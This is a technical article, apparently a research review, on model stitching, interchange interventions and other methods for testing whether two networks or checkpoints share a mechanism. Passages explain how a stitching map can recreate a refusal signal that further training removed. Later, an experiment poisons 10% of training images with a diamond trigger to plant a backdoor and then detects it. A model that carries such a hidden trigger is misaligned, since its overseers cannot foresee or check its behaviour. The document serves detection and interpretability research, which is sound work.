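Similar tests on the larger ResNet-50 gave mixed results. One test used a network trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures have altered textures so that a network must rely on shape. Another used a network that identifies ten bird species from spectrograms of their songs, with ten ImageNet classes used in place of the bird species.

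| Lower layers | Upper layers | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the output layer | Receiving network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stylized | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized | ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet | bird song | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| random noise | ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

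The bird-song result provides almost no evidence about how the bird network represents songs. The stitch beats the bird network only at the last junction, where that network contributes a single linear layer. Together, the map and that layer are just a linear probe on ImageNet features. The noise result is more convincing, because at block 3 the noise still passes through much of the trained ImageNet network.

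### A map that does more than translate

Smith and colleagues also tested the assumption that the map only translates between representations. They cut a digit network in two, stitched it back together, and trained the map with every label raised by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. At the later junctions, the stitched network learned the new labels without losing accuracy. The original network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart, so the map had changed the representation of a 7 into one that the rest of the network classified as an 8.

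Even with correct labels, stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%. The map may have learned to use the background colours, which the network had learned to ignore. Lower layers from the network trained on plain colours also improved the digit network, and lower layers from the digit network improved the colour network, so each appeared to have better representations than the other.

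Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, built self-stitched controls by inserting the same trainable map into each of two large vision models separately. Stitching the two models together did better than either control, so the map's extra capacity could not explain the whole gain.

Smith and colleagues found that untrained networks often stitched successfully in the colour and digit experiments. A linear probe could classify the colour patches perfectly from any depth of an untrained ResNet-18, and the greyscale digits with 83% to 98% accuracy. These tasks were therefore too easy for a successful stitch to show much about training. Bansal and colleagues' control, which uses an untrained lower half, would have revealed this problem in many of the experiments. On a harder task, an untrained network would fail to stitch, but two trained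 networks could still stitch successfully while relying on different cues.

Restricting the map does not easily prevent such stitches from working. Smith and colleagues penalised the size of the map's weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. Even when the penalty dominated the training loss, a colour network stitched into a digit network with at least 99.9% accuracy. Larger penalties disrupted this stitch, but they also disrupted stitching the colour network to itself.

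### Why separable clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think the stitches work because the inputs form well-separated clusters, one per class. The map only has to move each cluster to a place where the upper layers give the desired answer, whatever information formed the cluster.

Suppose the clusters have centres $c_1, \dots, c_K$ and the upper layers expect the classes at $m_1, \dots, m_K$. The stitching layer needs a matrix $A$ and a shift $b$ such that

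$$c_k A + b = m_k \quad \text{for every class } k.$$

A solution exists for any choice of targets if the differences $c_2 - c_1, \dots, c_K - c_1$ are linearly independent. Random centres in $d$ dimensions almost always meet this condition if there are at most $d + 1$ of them. The stitch maps an activation that deviates from its centre by $\varepsilon$ to $m_k + \varepsilon A$, which the upper layers classify correctly if $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

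For example, take three classes with centres at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The map

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = (1, 0)$$

moves the first centre to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. This is how a network can learn shifted labels through a linear map, with no change to its own weights.

Activations just before ResNet-50's output layer have 2,048 coordinates, so a linear map can send each of 1,000 random centres to any chosen point. Earlier junctions have fewer channels, and the map must use the same weights at every position in the image. This may be why noise failed at the first two junctions, although Smith and colleagues suggest that longer training might have helped.

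They checked the explanation by widening the noise clusters at one junction of a digit network with an accuracy of 98%. As the explanation predicts, accuracy fell, but only slightly, from 99.7% at a cluster radius of 0.5 to 97.3% at 0.9 and 96.0% at 1.0.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove more generally that a positive stitching penalty measures how much task information the fixed upper layers can use from their own lower layers but cannot get through the map. A ten-way label takes only about 3.3 bits to specify, so very different activations can supply it. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image networks, pairs often stitched well although their activations had little geometric similarity.

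They also show that two representations that are interchangeable for a detailed task are interchangeable for any coarser version of it, but the reverse need not hold. For language models, predicting the next token among tens of thousands is therefore a more demanding test than answering a yes-or-no question. Stitching models so that the result still classifies requests as harmful or harmless could be as easy as making the stitches between colours and digits.

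### Distant layers that look alike

*Model Stitching*, a 2022 workshop paper by Hernandez and colleagues, reports that a layer can be stitched to all earlier layers. This held across pairings of 16 small ResNets, with depth measured as a proportion of each network's length. Stitches from early layers into late ones did worse.

Hernandez and colleagues offered two main explanations. Networks may keep most of an image's detail through all their layers, so even their late activations contain the information that another network's earlier layers would have supplied. Or the map may be "hacking" the upper layers by producing unrealistic activations that happen to trigger the right answer. They compared the mapped activations with the receiving network's own, but the differences were too small and inconsistent to show which explanation was right.

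Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found much stronger evidence of unrealistic activations. As a basic check, they first tested whether each method rates a layer as most similar to itself, or to the corresponding layer of a network trained from another seed. The table gives the share of layers that each method identified correctly in ResNet-18 and ViT-Ti, a small vision transformer.

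| Method | ResNet-18, same network | ViT-Ti, same network | ResNet-18, other seed | ViT-Ti, other seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Error of the direct match | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19% | 18% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

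Within a single network, task-loss matching often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. Direct matching always rated each layer as most similar to itself. Because each task-loss map started from the direct-matching solution, training on the task loss caused the error.

To find out what training had changed, Balogh and Jelasity built a detector for each layer to separate its normal activations from unfamiliar ones. The detectors could usually distinguish the output of a task-loss map from the layer's own activations, often perfectly. This was true even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the map started as the identity and needed no training. The upper layers produced the right answers from activations unlike any they normally receive, which undermines the third assumption.

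Direct matching did better because it is fitted to reproduce the layer's own activations. When the fit was poor, the stitched network usually performed badly too, so the failure was visible. Direct matching had only a small advantage between transformers from different seeds, where every method performed poorly. The low Procrustes scores between seeds may partly reflect scale, since Balogh and Jelasity did not divide the activation matrices by their sizes. Without that step, a layer with small activations can look close to many others.

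Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-loss matching useful for showing that two representations are dissimilar. If a map trained on the task cannot make the upper layers work, a less flexible one is unlikely to. But this assumes that training finds a good map. Mai and colleagues stitched the vision model DINOv2 into SigLIP 2 after layer 2 of 24, using a small two-layer network as the map. Training the map on the task alone gave 25.1% accuracy at classifying satellite images. When they first trained it to reproduce SigLIP 2's final features, accuracy reached 51.7%, so poor optimisation largely explains the original failure.

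### Matching the later layers as well

Direct matching also has a weakness, because the upper layers can amplify a small error at the junction. Mai and colleagues saw this most clearly at early junctions, where a close match still left a much larger error in the final features.

*Functional latent alignment*, a method from 2025, addresses this by matching the later layers as well. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, define it as follows, in the notation used here. Let $B_{\ell\to l}$ be the layers of the receiving network from the junction $\ell$ up to layer $l$, and let $L$ be its output layer. The map $T$ minimises

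$$\sum_{l=\ell}^{L-1} C_l\,\frac{\lVert B_{\ell\to l}(T(A_{\le\ell}(x))) - B_{\le l}(x)\rVert}{\lVert B_{\le l}(x)\rVert},$$

averaged over inputs, where the weights $C_l$ add up to one. The term for $l = \ell$ is the direct-matching error, and the others penalise errors that grow in later layers. The method uses no labels, so the map gains nothing from a right answer that it reaches through the wrong activations.

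In the 2025 experiments, the images used to train the map contained small markers that revealed the class. Neither original network had seen such markers. Task-loss maps learned to rely on them and did worse on clean images, while functional latent alignment still worked on clean images. But it also relied on markers at fixed locations when stitching deep layers of an ImageNet network into one trained on CIFAR-10.

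Matching the receiving network's activations also fails to distinguish networks that use different cues. If every zero in the training images is red, a map can send one network's representation of "red" to the other's representation of "zero" and reproduce the receiving network's activations at the junction and in all later layers. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that networks with different cues looked similar in deep layers under every standard method, including direct matching and functional latent alignment.

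### Testing what each network ignores

Their solution, *invariance-aware stitching*, also takes into account which differences between inputs the lower layers ignore. It works in four steps:

1. Take a training image $x$ and record its activation at the junction in network A.
2. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels until A's lower layers give nearly the same activation. Call the resulting image $x'$.
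3. Train the map on images like $x'$, so that the stitched network responds to each one as network B does.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

Suppose A recognises only colours and $x$ is a red zero. A represents any red image the same way as $x$, so $x'$ will probably not contain a zero. There is then nothing in $x'$ to make B, which recognises shapes, respond to it as a zero, and the map can't learn to associate red with zero. If both networks recognise shapes, $x'$ keeps the features that A used to recognise $x$ as a zero, and B is more likely to respond to $x'$ in the same way.

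With this change, agreement between the stitched network and B dropped sharply when the networks relied on different cues. The maps also relied much less on markers that neither network had seen, including when the two networks differed only in their random seed. The change works with direct matching, functional latent alignment, and training the stitched network to imitate B's outputs. It does not help when the map learns from the true labels, because that training does not use B's response to $x'$.

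Maps trained to imitate B's outputs still used the added markers to some extent. In a larger vision transformer, they failed to recover the identity map when Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched the network to itself. A low score is also hard to interpret, since two networks might treat ordinary images alike and differ only on the strange images that the method generates. All the experiments were on image classifiers. Text tokens are discrete and cannot be adjusted gradually like pixels, so a version for language models would have to adjust token embeddings or search over texts.

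### Stitching checkpoints of one run

Two checkpoints of one language model are much more alike than a colour network and a digit network. They share their early training and usually much of their data, and predicting text takes far more information than naming one of ten digits. A successful stitch is therefore less likely to connect completely different representations. But the cues behind a behaviour can still change, as when Pythia-1B's verb choices came to depend less on word endings and more on grammatical categories. If both cues pick out the same sentences in the stitching data, a trained map can substitute one for the other.

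A map can also rebuild a signal that further training removed. Imagine a residual stream with two coordinates, the first for "this request is harmful" and the second for "refuse". On a harmful request, the early checkpoint's lower layers produce $(1, 1)$, and its upper layers refuse because they read the second coordinate. Now consider two possible later checkpoints:

- In one, further training has removed the refusal signal, so the same request gives $(1, 0)$.
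- The other is an exact copy of the early checkpoint with its stream rotated by 45 degrees, so the request gives $(1.41, 0)$.

The table shows how strong a refusal signal the early upper layers read from each, ignoring normalisation. The maps come from direct matching on requests that differ only in how harmful they are.

| Map at the junction | Refusal signal removed | Stream rotated |
|---|---|---|
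| Identity | 0 | 0 |
| Procrustes | 0.71 | 1 |
| Affine | 1 | 1 |

The affine map restores the refusal signal completely in both cases. It was fitted to early-checkpoint activations in which harmful requests go with refusals, so it adds the refusal signal when the input lacks it. A researcher who saw the stitched model refuse might conclude that the later lower layers still supplied the signal. Task-loss matching on refusals would encourage the same repair. The Procrustes map gives different results in the two cases, but it also restores 71% of the missing signal, because the data don't prevent it from turning the "harmful" direction towards the "refuse" direction.

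Fitting the map on more varied text limits this kind of repair. For instance, the early checkpoint might represent harm, but no signal to refuse, in a news report about a crime. A linear map cannot add the refusal signal to harmful requests without also adding it to such reports, unless it can use some other difference between them. Researchers could fit the map on ordinary text, freeze it, and then test refusals.

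An identity stitch has no map to make the repair, so if the behaviour survives, the early checkpoint's upper layers must be getting the information they need from the later checkpoint's activations or computing it themselves. But a failure is ambiguous, as with the faded feature earlier, because the identity gives zero in both columns of the table. The source of a change in behaviour is also hard to locate. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) stitched base and fine-tuned language models without a learned map. They point out that a return to the base model's behaviour may mean either that fine-tuning made its change below the junction or that the layers above it cannot overcome the base model's activations.

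## What would show that the same mechanism has survived?

The best evidence that a *mechanism* (the chain of internal computations by which a network produces a behaviour) has survived further training comes from interventions. Changing the mechanism should have the effects that researchers predicted beforehand at both checkpoints, even on inputs where a different mechanism would behave differently. Two checkpoints can have similar activations and give the same answers without sharing a mechanism, so anyone who calls them "the same" needs to state what they share. The table lists five claims about what checkpoints share, from weakest to strongest.

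| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same geometry | a rotation fits well on new text | weak directions that matter for the behaviour |
| Same decodable content | probes read the behaviour's signal equally well at both checkpoints | whether the network uses the signal |
| Interchangeable activations | a stitched network keeps the behaviour | which information the upper layers rely on |
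| Same causal role | swapping or removing the signal has the predicted effect at both checkpoints | the steps that produce the signal, and untested inputs |
| Same computation | the relevant weights match after a change of basis, or every step passes the causal tests on inputs that separate rival mechanisms | very little if the weights match, otherwise rivals that nobody has tested |

An exact rotation would preserve everything a linear probe can read, but an approximate one may miss the signal of interest. A mechanism can survive while most of the surrounding activations change, so the stronger claim that the mechanism survived can be true even when the weaker claim that the activations match overall is false.

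### Three counterexamples

Suppose the residual stream has one coordinate for feature A and one for feature B, and the two features always occur together in the data, so every activation is $(0, 0)$ or $(1, 1)$. The early checkpoint's upper layers read A, while the later checkpoint's read B. However much of this data we test, the activations match perfectly, the outputs agree on every example, and stitching works in both directions. But on an input with A and without B, the activation is $(1, 0)$, so the early checkpoint outputs 1 and the later one outputs 0.

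In the second counterexample, the behaviour depends on a direction that accounts for 0.1% of the variance. A map that sets this direction to zero and reproduces everything else has an explained variance of 0.999, although it has lost the behaviour's signal.

Something similar happens in real models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the extremely large values that appear in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Because of these values, a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained share $U$ splits into

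$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. A Procrustes map can likewise score well by matching the main direction while missing much of the rest. Leaving out the first token lowered the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. For models like Qwen, researchers have to remove the direction itself before they compute the score.

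In the third counterexample, the fit is poor but the mechanism is intact. The main direction in Pythia-160M holds about 93% of the variance. Suppose a direction that large appeared between two checkpoints, uncorrelated with the rest, while all the other activations stayed the same. If the later activations have a squared size of 100, the early ones have 7. The best rotation leaves the old directions where they are and explains only 7% of the later variance. When the later activations are mapped to the early ones, the explained variance is $1 - 93/7$, or about −1,230%. The old mechanism can still work exactly as before, as long as the later layers compensate for RMSNorm, which shrinks the old signals when the activation vector grows.

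### The fit inside the behaviour's own subspace

To address the second and third counterexamples, researchers can measure the fit only along the directions that matter for the behaviour. Let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions at the later checkpoint, and let $P = VV^\top$ be the projection onto them. With the early activations $X$, the later activations $Y$ and the fitted rotation $R$, the explained variance inside this subspace is

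$$1 - \frac{\lVert (XR - Y)P\rVert^2}{\lVert YP\rVert^2}.$$

This score is 0 instead of 0.999 for the map that loses the behaviour's signal, and 1 instead of 0.07 for the checkpoint that gained a large feature.

A probe may find directions that carry information the network never uses, so the directions should be identified by intervention, for example by showing that the behaviour stops when they are removed. Finding the directions separately at each checkpoint also helps, because multiplying the early ones by $R$ should give the later ones if the mechanism has only changed basis.

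The largest directions dominate the fit, so researchers should repeat the fit without them before concluding from a low score that the signal has changed.

This test cannot detect the first counterexample. Features A and B form a single direction in that data, and this direction fits perfectly.

### One rotation for all the layers and weights

As Gong and colleagues emphasise, a pure change of basis must apply the same rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. This requirement gives a demanding test with two parts.

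In the first part, researchers fit one rotation to the activations from all layers together and a separate rotation at each layer, then compare their errors on new text. If the separate rotations have much lower error, the checkpoints differ by more than a change of basis. The single rotation must also have lower error than leaving the activations unrotated.

The second part uses weights. After folding in the normalisation gains, researchers rotate the early checkpoint's weights and compare them with the later ones:

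$$R^\top W_{\text{in}}^{\text{early}} \approx W_{\text{in}}^{\text{late}}, \qquad W_{\text{out}}^{\text{early}}\,R \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\text{late}}.$$

The evidence is how closely the rotated network's weights match the later checkpoint's. Running the rotated network would prove nothing, because it computes the same function as the early checkpoint whatever $R$ is.

Theus and colleagues use this kind of matching for independently trained transformers. They look for one rotation of the whole residual stream and the best pairing of neurons and attention heads in each layer. They compare heads by two matrix products, one that determines where the head attends and one that determines what it copies, because many different weights give the same products. Checkpoints from the same run usually don't need this pairing.

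Theus and colleagues matched separately trained GPT-2 models and then found straight paths between their weights along which the loss rose little or not at all. Such a path is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than weights that agree, because averaging Singh's transformer copies did not raise the loss either, although their attention weights differed.

If all the weights match, the two checkpoints compute the same function on every input, including inputs where features A and B differ. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because further training also changes weights that don't affect the behaviour. In McCann's bracket model, removing either of two attention heads barely changed the loss, although their weights were about as large as those of important heads. Weights in such heads can differ between checkpoints without affecting the mechanism.

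Researchers can restrict the comparison to the components that matter, or rotate one of these components from the early checkpoint and put it into the later one. If the later checkpoint behaves the same with the early component, the two versions of the component do the same job there. *Weight Patching* (2026) relies on swapped weights to decide which parameters are the source of a behaviour, and uses swapped activations as supporting evidence.

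### Swapping part of an activation

An *interchange intervention* tests what a signal does by copying it from the network's processing of one input into its processing of another. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes the method for a single network. Researchers write down a simple causal model of the behaviour, such as "detect harm, then refuse if there is any". The causal model predicts how each swap should change the output, and a swap succeeds if the network's output changes as predicted. The share of successful swaps is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

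To compare checkpoints, the signal comes from one checkpoint and goes into the other. Let $h_{\text{early}}$ be the early checkpoint's activation on one input and $h_{\text{late}}$ the later checkpoint's activation on another. With $P$ the projection onto the behaviour's subspace, the later checkpoint continues from

$$h' = h_{\text{late}}(I - P) + h_{\text{early}}RP.$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, harm lay along $(1, 0)$ and French along $(0, 1)$ at the first checkpoint, and the second was a rotated copy. A harmful request in French gives the second checkpoint the activation $(-0.2, 1.4)$, which becomes $(1, 1)$ when rotated back. A harmless English request gives the first checkpoint the activation $(0, 0)$. Swapping in only the harm signal changes this to $(1, 0)$, which should make the first checkpoint refuse in English. Swapping the whole activation, as a stitch does, would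 also bring in the French signal, so it could not show that the harm signal works by itself.

Using different inputs for the two activations makes the test more demanding. If both activations come from the same input and the checkpoints already give the same answer to it, a swap that transfers nothing may leave the answer unchanged and look successful. Swaps on the same input are informative when the checkpoints behave differently. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) used them on Llama-7B and two fine-tuned versions that were better at tracking entities in a text. The fine-tuned models used the same mechanism as the base model, with some added components. Copying the outputs of one group of the fine-tuned models' attention heads, the "value fetchers", into the base model was enough to give it their performance.

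Sharma and Trivedi show which controls such swaps need. In their stitched models, several behaviours, including refusal, moved back towards those of the base model. Noise of the same size did not move refusal back, and activations from unrelated text produced gibberish, so the result depended on the base model's representation of the same prompt. They also counted incoherent answers separately, since these can look like a change in behaviour. They swapped in both directions and found that some behaviours needed many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove.

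### Model Alignment Search

The signal's directions need not be known beforehand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which finds them in a single network. DAS learns a rotation by gradient descent, so that swapping the first few rotated coordinates has the effect the causal model predicts. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extended this to several networks at once:

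1. Give each network $i$ its own matrix $Q_i$, a rotation multiplied by an overall scale. An activation $h$ becomes $hQ_i$.
2. Choose how many coordinates the networks should share. Let $D$ be the matrix that keeps these coordinates and sets the others to zero.
3. Take an activation $h_s$ from a source network $s$ and put its shared coordinates into the activation $h_t$ of a target network $t$:

$$h' = \big(h_tQ_t(I - D) + h_sQ_sD\big)\,Q_t^{-1}.$$

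4. Train the matrices so that the target network gives the output predicted for the swap, with both networks frozen.
5. Test the swaps on new data, and report the accuracy of the worst direction.

With two networks, training uses swaps in both directions between them and swaps within each one. The swaps within a network encourage the shared coordinates to contain only information that affects behaviour.

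Grant mainly tested small networks on counting. A sequence contained up to 20 object tokens followed by a trigger, and the network had to answer with the same number of response tokens. For example, moving the count from a sequence with three objects into one with seven should make the network produce three response tokens.

Grant first compared GRUs, a type of recurrent network, that differed only in their random seed. With as few as four coordinates, Model Alignment Search worked about as well between these networks as DAS did within one. Stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of rank two. Grant argues that stitching is the less demanding test, because the map can use directions that the source network ignores. A stitch also replaces the whole activation, so the map only needs to produce one activation that works for each answer. Model Alignment Search replaces only part of the target's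 activation, and that part has to work with the normal variation in the rest.

Representations can have similar geometry without playing the same causal role. CKA gave high similarity scores for GRUs and small transformers trained on the same task, but swaps between them worked poorly. Earlier research suggests this is because a GRU keeps the count in its hidden state, while the transformers count again at each step and so have no stored count to swap.

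The method also found that GRUs trained on related tasks represented number differently. Some had to round the number of objects to a multiple of three, and others had to give its remainder after division by four. DAS found a single variable for the number in both kinds of network, but moving it to or from a network trained on ordinary counting worked less well than DAS within one network.

Grant fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on either toxic or nontoxic text, then scored each swap by the share of the source model's own tokens that the target model predicted afterward. Swaps scored higher between toxic models than between toxic and nontoxic ones, but the nontoxic models showed no significant difference of this kind. Toxic and nontoxic models produce different text, so the result may reflect many differences in style and content and does not isolate a mechanism for toxicity.

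Grant notes that the swapped coordinates may still contain irrelevant activity. Like trained stitching maps, the matrices may also connect signals that only occur together, such as features A and B, so the test data should include inputs where only one is present.

### Flexible maps can match almost anything

Model Alignment Search uses rotations for these comparisons. More flexible maps can make the test meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some invertible map will make any algorithm pass every interchange intervention on any network, under five conditions:

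- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so that no two inputs have the same activation.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to line up with the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm on the task.

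The second condition means that a map can recover the exact input from its activation. The third means that, for every swap, the map can output an activation that leads to the predicted answer. The map can therefore implement the algorithm itself, however the network works. The proof covers swaps whose values some input could have produced, which are the swaps researchers normally use.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm works out the order of the names and then uses it to choose the answer. With flexible non-linear maps, it perfectly matched untrained, randomly initialised Pythia models. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

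Pythia-410M began to learn the task around step 3,000, but a map with eight non-linear layers gave almost perfect results at every checkpoint, including the one before training began. Orthogonal maps were almost perfect only for the finished model, and their accuracy followed the model's performance more closely. They still sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

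The maps did badly when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so testing on new kinds of content can expose maps that have memorised their examples. As another control, researchers can repeat the whole procedure on a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared. If the swaps also work there, the map itself is producing at least part of the effect.

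*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an older argument in philosophy that almost any physical system implements almost any computation under a suitable translation. Philosophers had hoped to rule this out by requiring the system to have the right causes and effects. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough if the translation can be arbitrarily complex.

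*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that a map may pass intervention tests because it is complex enough to do so, and that the score by itself cannot rule this out. As partial safeguards, it proposes matching each variable of the algorithm to a separate part of the network, checking for causal effects that the map assumes away, and changing several variables at once. For two checkpoints, a rotation is the natural map to start with because the architecture allows it, whereas a non-linear map has no such justification.

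### Removing components

A swap shows what a signal does after it reaches the later layers, while removing components helps to show which parts of the network produce the signal and respond to it. Researchers can apply McCann's method of averaging out one component at a time to both checkpoints. If the mechanism has survived, removing the same component should affect the behaviour by a similar amount in each. A good rotation does not guarantee this, as McCann found with separately trained models.

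The effects should be measured directly, because McCann found that a common shortcut, estimating them from the gradient, can fail badly in trained models. Across five bracket models, the correlation between estimated and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and in Pythia-70m it was 0.05. Averaging the gradient along the path from the average activation to the actual one raised the Pythia correlation to 0.98.

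Measured effects are also noisy, which limits how high the correlation between checkpoints could be. That limit can be estimated by splitting the prompts in half and correlating the two sets of effects at a single checkpoint. Removing one component at a time can also miss backups. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, but removing both would reveal their role.

It helps to test the procedure on a known change. McCann damaged a copy of the bracket model by altering only its output weights for nesting depth. The measure of the model's output error rose almost a thousandfold, so it was sensitive to that kind of damage.

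### Inputs where rival mechanisms disagree

Testing the first counterexample requires inputs that separate features A and B. For example, a model might refuse because it detects harmful intent, or because it detects alarming words. Most harmful requests have both, so either mechanism would usually lead to a refusal. The table shows where their predictions differ.

| Request | Mechanism that detects intent | Mechanism that detects words |
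|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in alarming words | refuses | refuses |
| Harmful, in mild words | refuses | answers |
| Harmless, in alarming words ("How do I kill a frozen program?") | answers | refuses |
| Harmless, in mild words | answers | answers |

If the early checkpoint matches one column and the later checkpoint matches the other, the mechanism has changed, even if their activations align well. If both match the same column, this rival explanation is unlikely to account for the behaviour.

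When no natural text separates two features, researchers can try to separate them inside the network by swapping in the signal for one while leaving the other unchanged. This may create activations that the network never normally produces, so if natural text that separates the features does exist, results from it are better evidence.

Tests of this kind can exclude only the rival explanations that someone has thought of. Ordinary test inputs, for example, won't contain the hidden trigger that activates a backdoor behaviour.

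### Comparing functions on every input

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid choosing test inputs by computing similarity from the weights alone. Their method, *tensor similarity*, works for networks built only from sums and products. A basic layer of this kind multiplies two linear readings of its input $x$:

$$f(x) = D\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big).$$

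Here $L$, $R$ and $D$ are weight matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. (This $R$ is not the Procrustes rotation.) The output is a polynomial in $x$, so its coefficients describe the function completely.

Different weights can give the same polynomial. If $L$ reads $x_1$ and $R$ reads $x_2$, the layer computes $x_1x_2$. Exchanging $L$ and $R$ gives $x_2x_1$, which is the same function. A direct comparison of the weights would find no similarity, whereas tensor similarity first removes such differences. It then computes

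$$\mathrm{sim}(f, g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)\cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert g(x)\rVert^2}}, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The averages cover all possible Gaussian inputs and can be computed exactly with algebra, without sampling. The similarity equals 1 only if the two networks compute the same function, up to a positive constant factor. In the first counterexample, the functions $f = a$ and $g = b$ agree on all the data, but their tensor similarity is 0.

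Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a backdoor. They trained a network on photographs of house numbers, then added a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labelled those images "9". The network learned to classify 96% of images with the diamond as "9", while its accuracy on clean images stayed high. The table shows how well each measure separated checkpoints from before and after the backdoor. The score is the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the groups.

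| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The outputs on images with the diamond separated the checkpoints best, but using them requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without that knowledge and linked it to the right output.

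Tensor similarity between checkpoints also showed that a network learning modular addition kept reorganising after its accuracy on new examples had become perfect. Across 101 checkpoints of a two-layer language model, it showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions, while other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

Tensor similarity does not yet apply to ordinary transformers, whose softmax and activation functions are not polynomials. It also compares the functions that networks compute, regardless of how they divide the computation between neurons and layers. A similarity of 1 rules out a hidden difference in behaviour, but two networks could compute the same function through different intermediate steps. A lower value can be hard to interpret because Gaussian inputs look nothing like real text or images, and the networks may differ only on inputs they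 never receive.

### A refusal behaviour before and after further training

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests both before and after another stage of training. At the early checkpoint, researchers have found a direction that carries the decision to refuse. They hypothesize that the lower layers detect harmful intent and write a refusal signal, which the upper layers turn into a refusal. They record their predictions and the thresholds for success, then run the tests in order.

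| Test | Result if the mechanism survived | Meaning of other results |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fit inside the refusal subspace | a rotation fitted on ordinary text maps the signal accurately | if only a linear map works, the signal has changed in strength or mixed with others; if neither works, it has gone or is no longer linear |
| 2. One rotation for all layers and weights | one rotation fits every layer, and the important weights match | something besides the basis has changed, perhaps unrelated to refusal |
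| 3. Swaps in both directions | adding the signal causes refusals and removing it stops them | depends on which direction fails |
| 4. Removing components | the same components matter at both checkpoints | different parts now produce the signal or respond to it |
| 5. Requests that separate intent from wording | both checkpoints follow the "intent" predictions | the model now uses a different cue |

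If the weights match in the second test, the remaining tests are mainly checks. If the weights don't match, the researchers go on to the remaining tests, because the mismatch may come from other abilities the model has learned.

In the third test, putting the early signal into the later checkpoint shows whether the later upper layers still respond to it, and putting the later signal into the early checkpoint shows whether the later lower layers still write it in the old form. If only the first swap works, the later model can still respond to the old signal but probably triggers refusals in another way. If only the second works, the later model still writes the signal, but its upper layers no longer use it. A probe would still detect the signal in that case, even though it no longer causes refusals.

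Real results are likely to be mixed. In an invented example, the rotation explains only 60% of the variance overall but 96% inside the refusal subspace, so most of the change lies outside that subspace. Separate rotations fit no better than a single one, but many weights differ. Swaps succeed more than 90% of the time in both directions. Removing components affects the two checkpoints similarly in the upper layers but differently in the lower ones. The early checkpoint refuses 40% of harmless requests that contain alarming words, and the later one refuses 5%.

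The upper layers in this example still respond to the same refusal signal, so that part of the mechanism has survived. The lower layers now produce that signal under different conditions and rely less on alarming words. A monitor that reads the signal could still predict refusals, but an explanation of why the early model refused would no longer be true of the later one.
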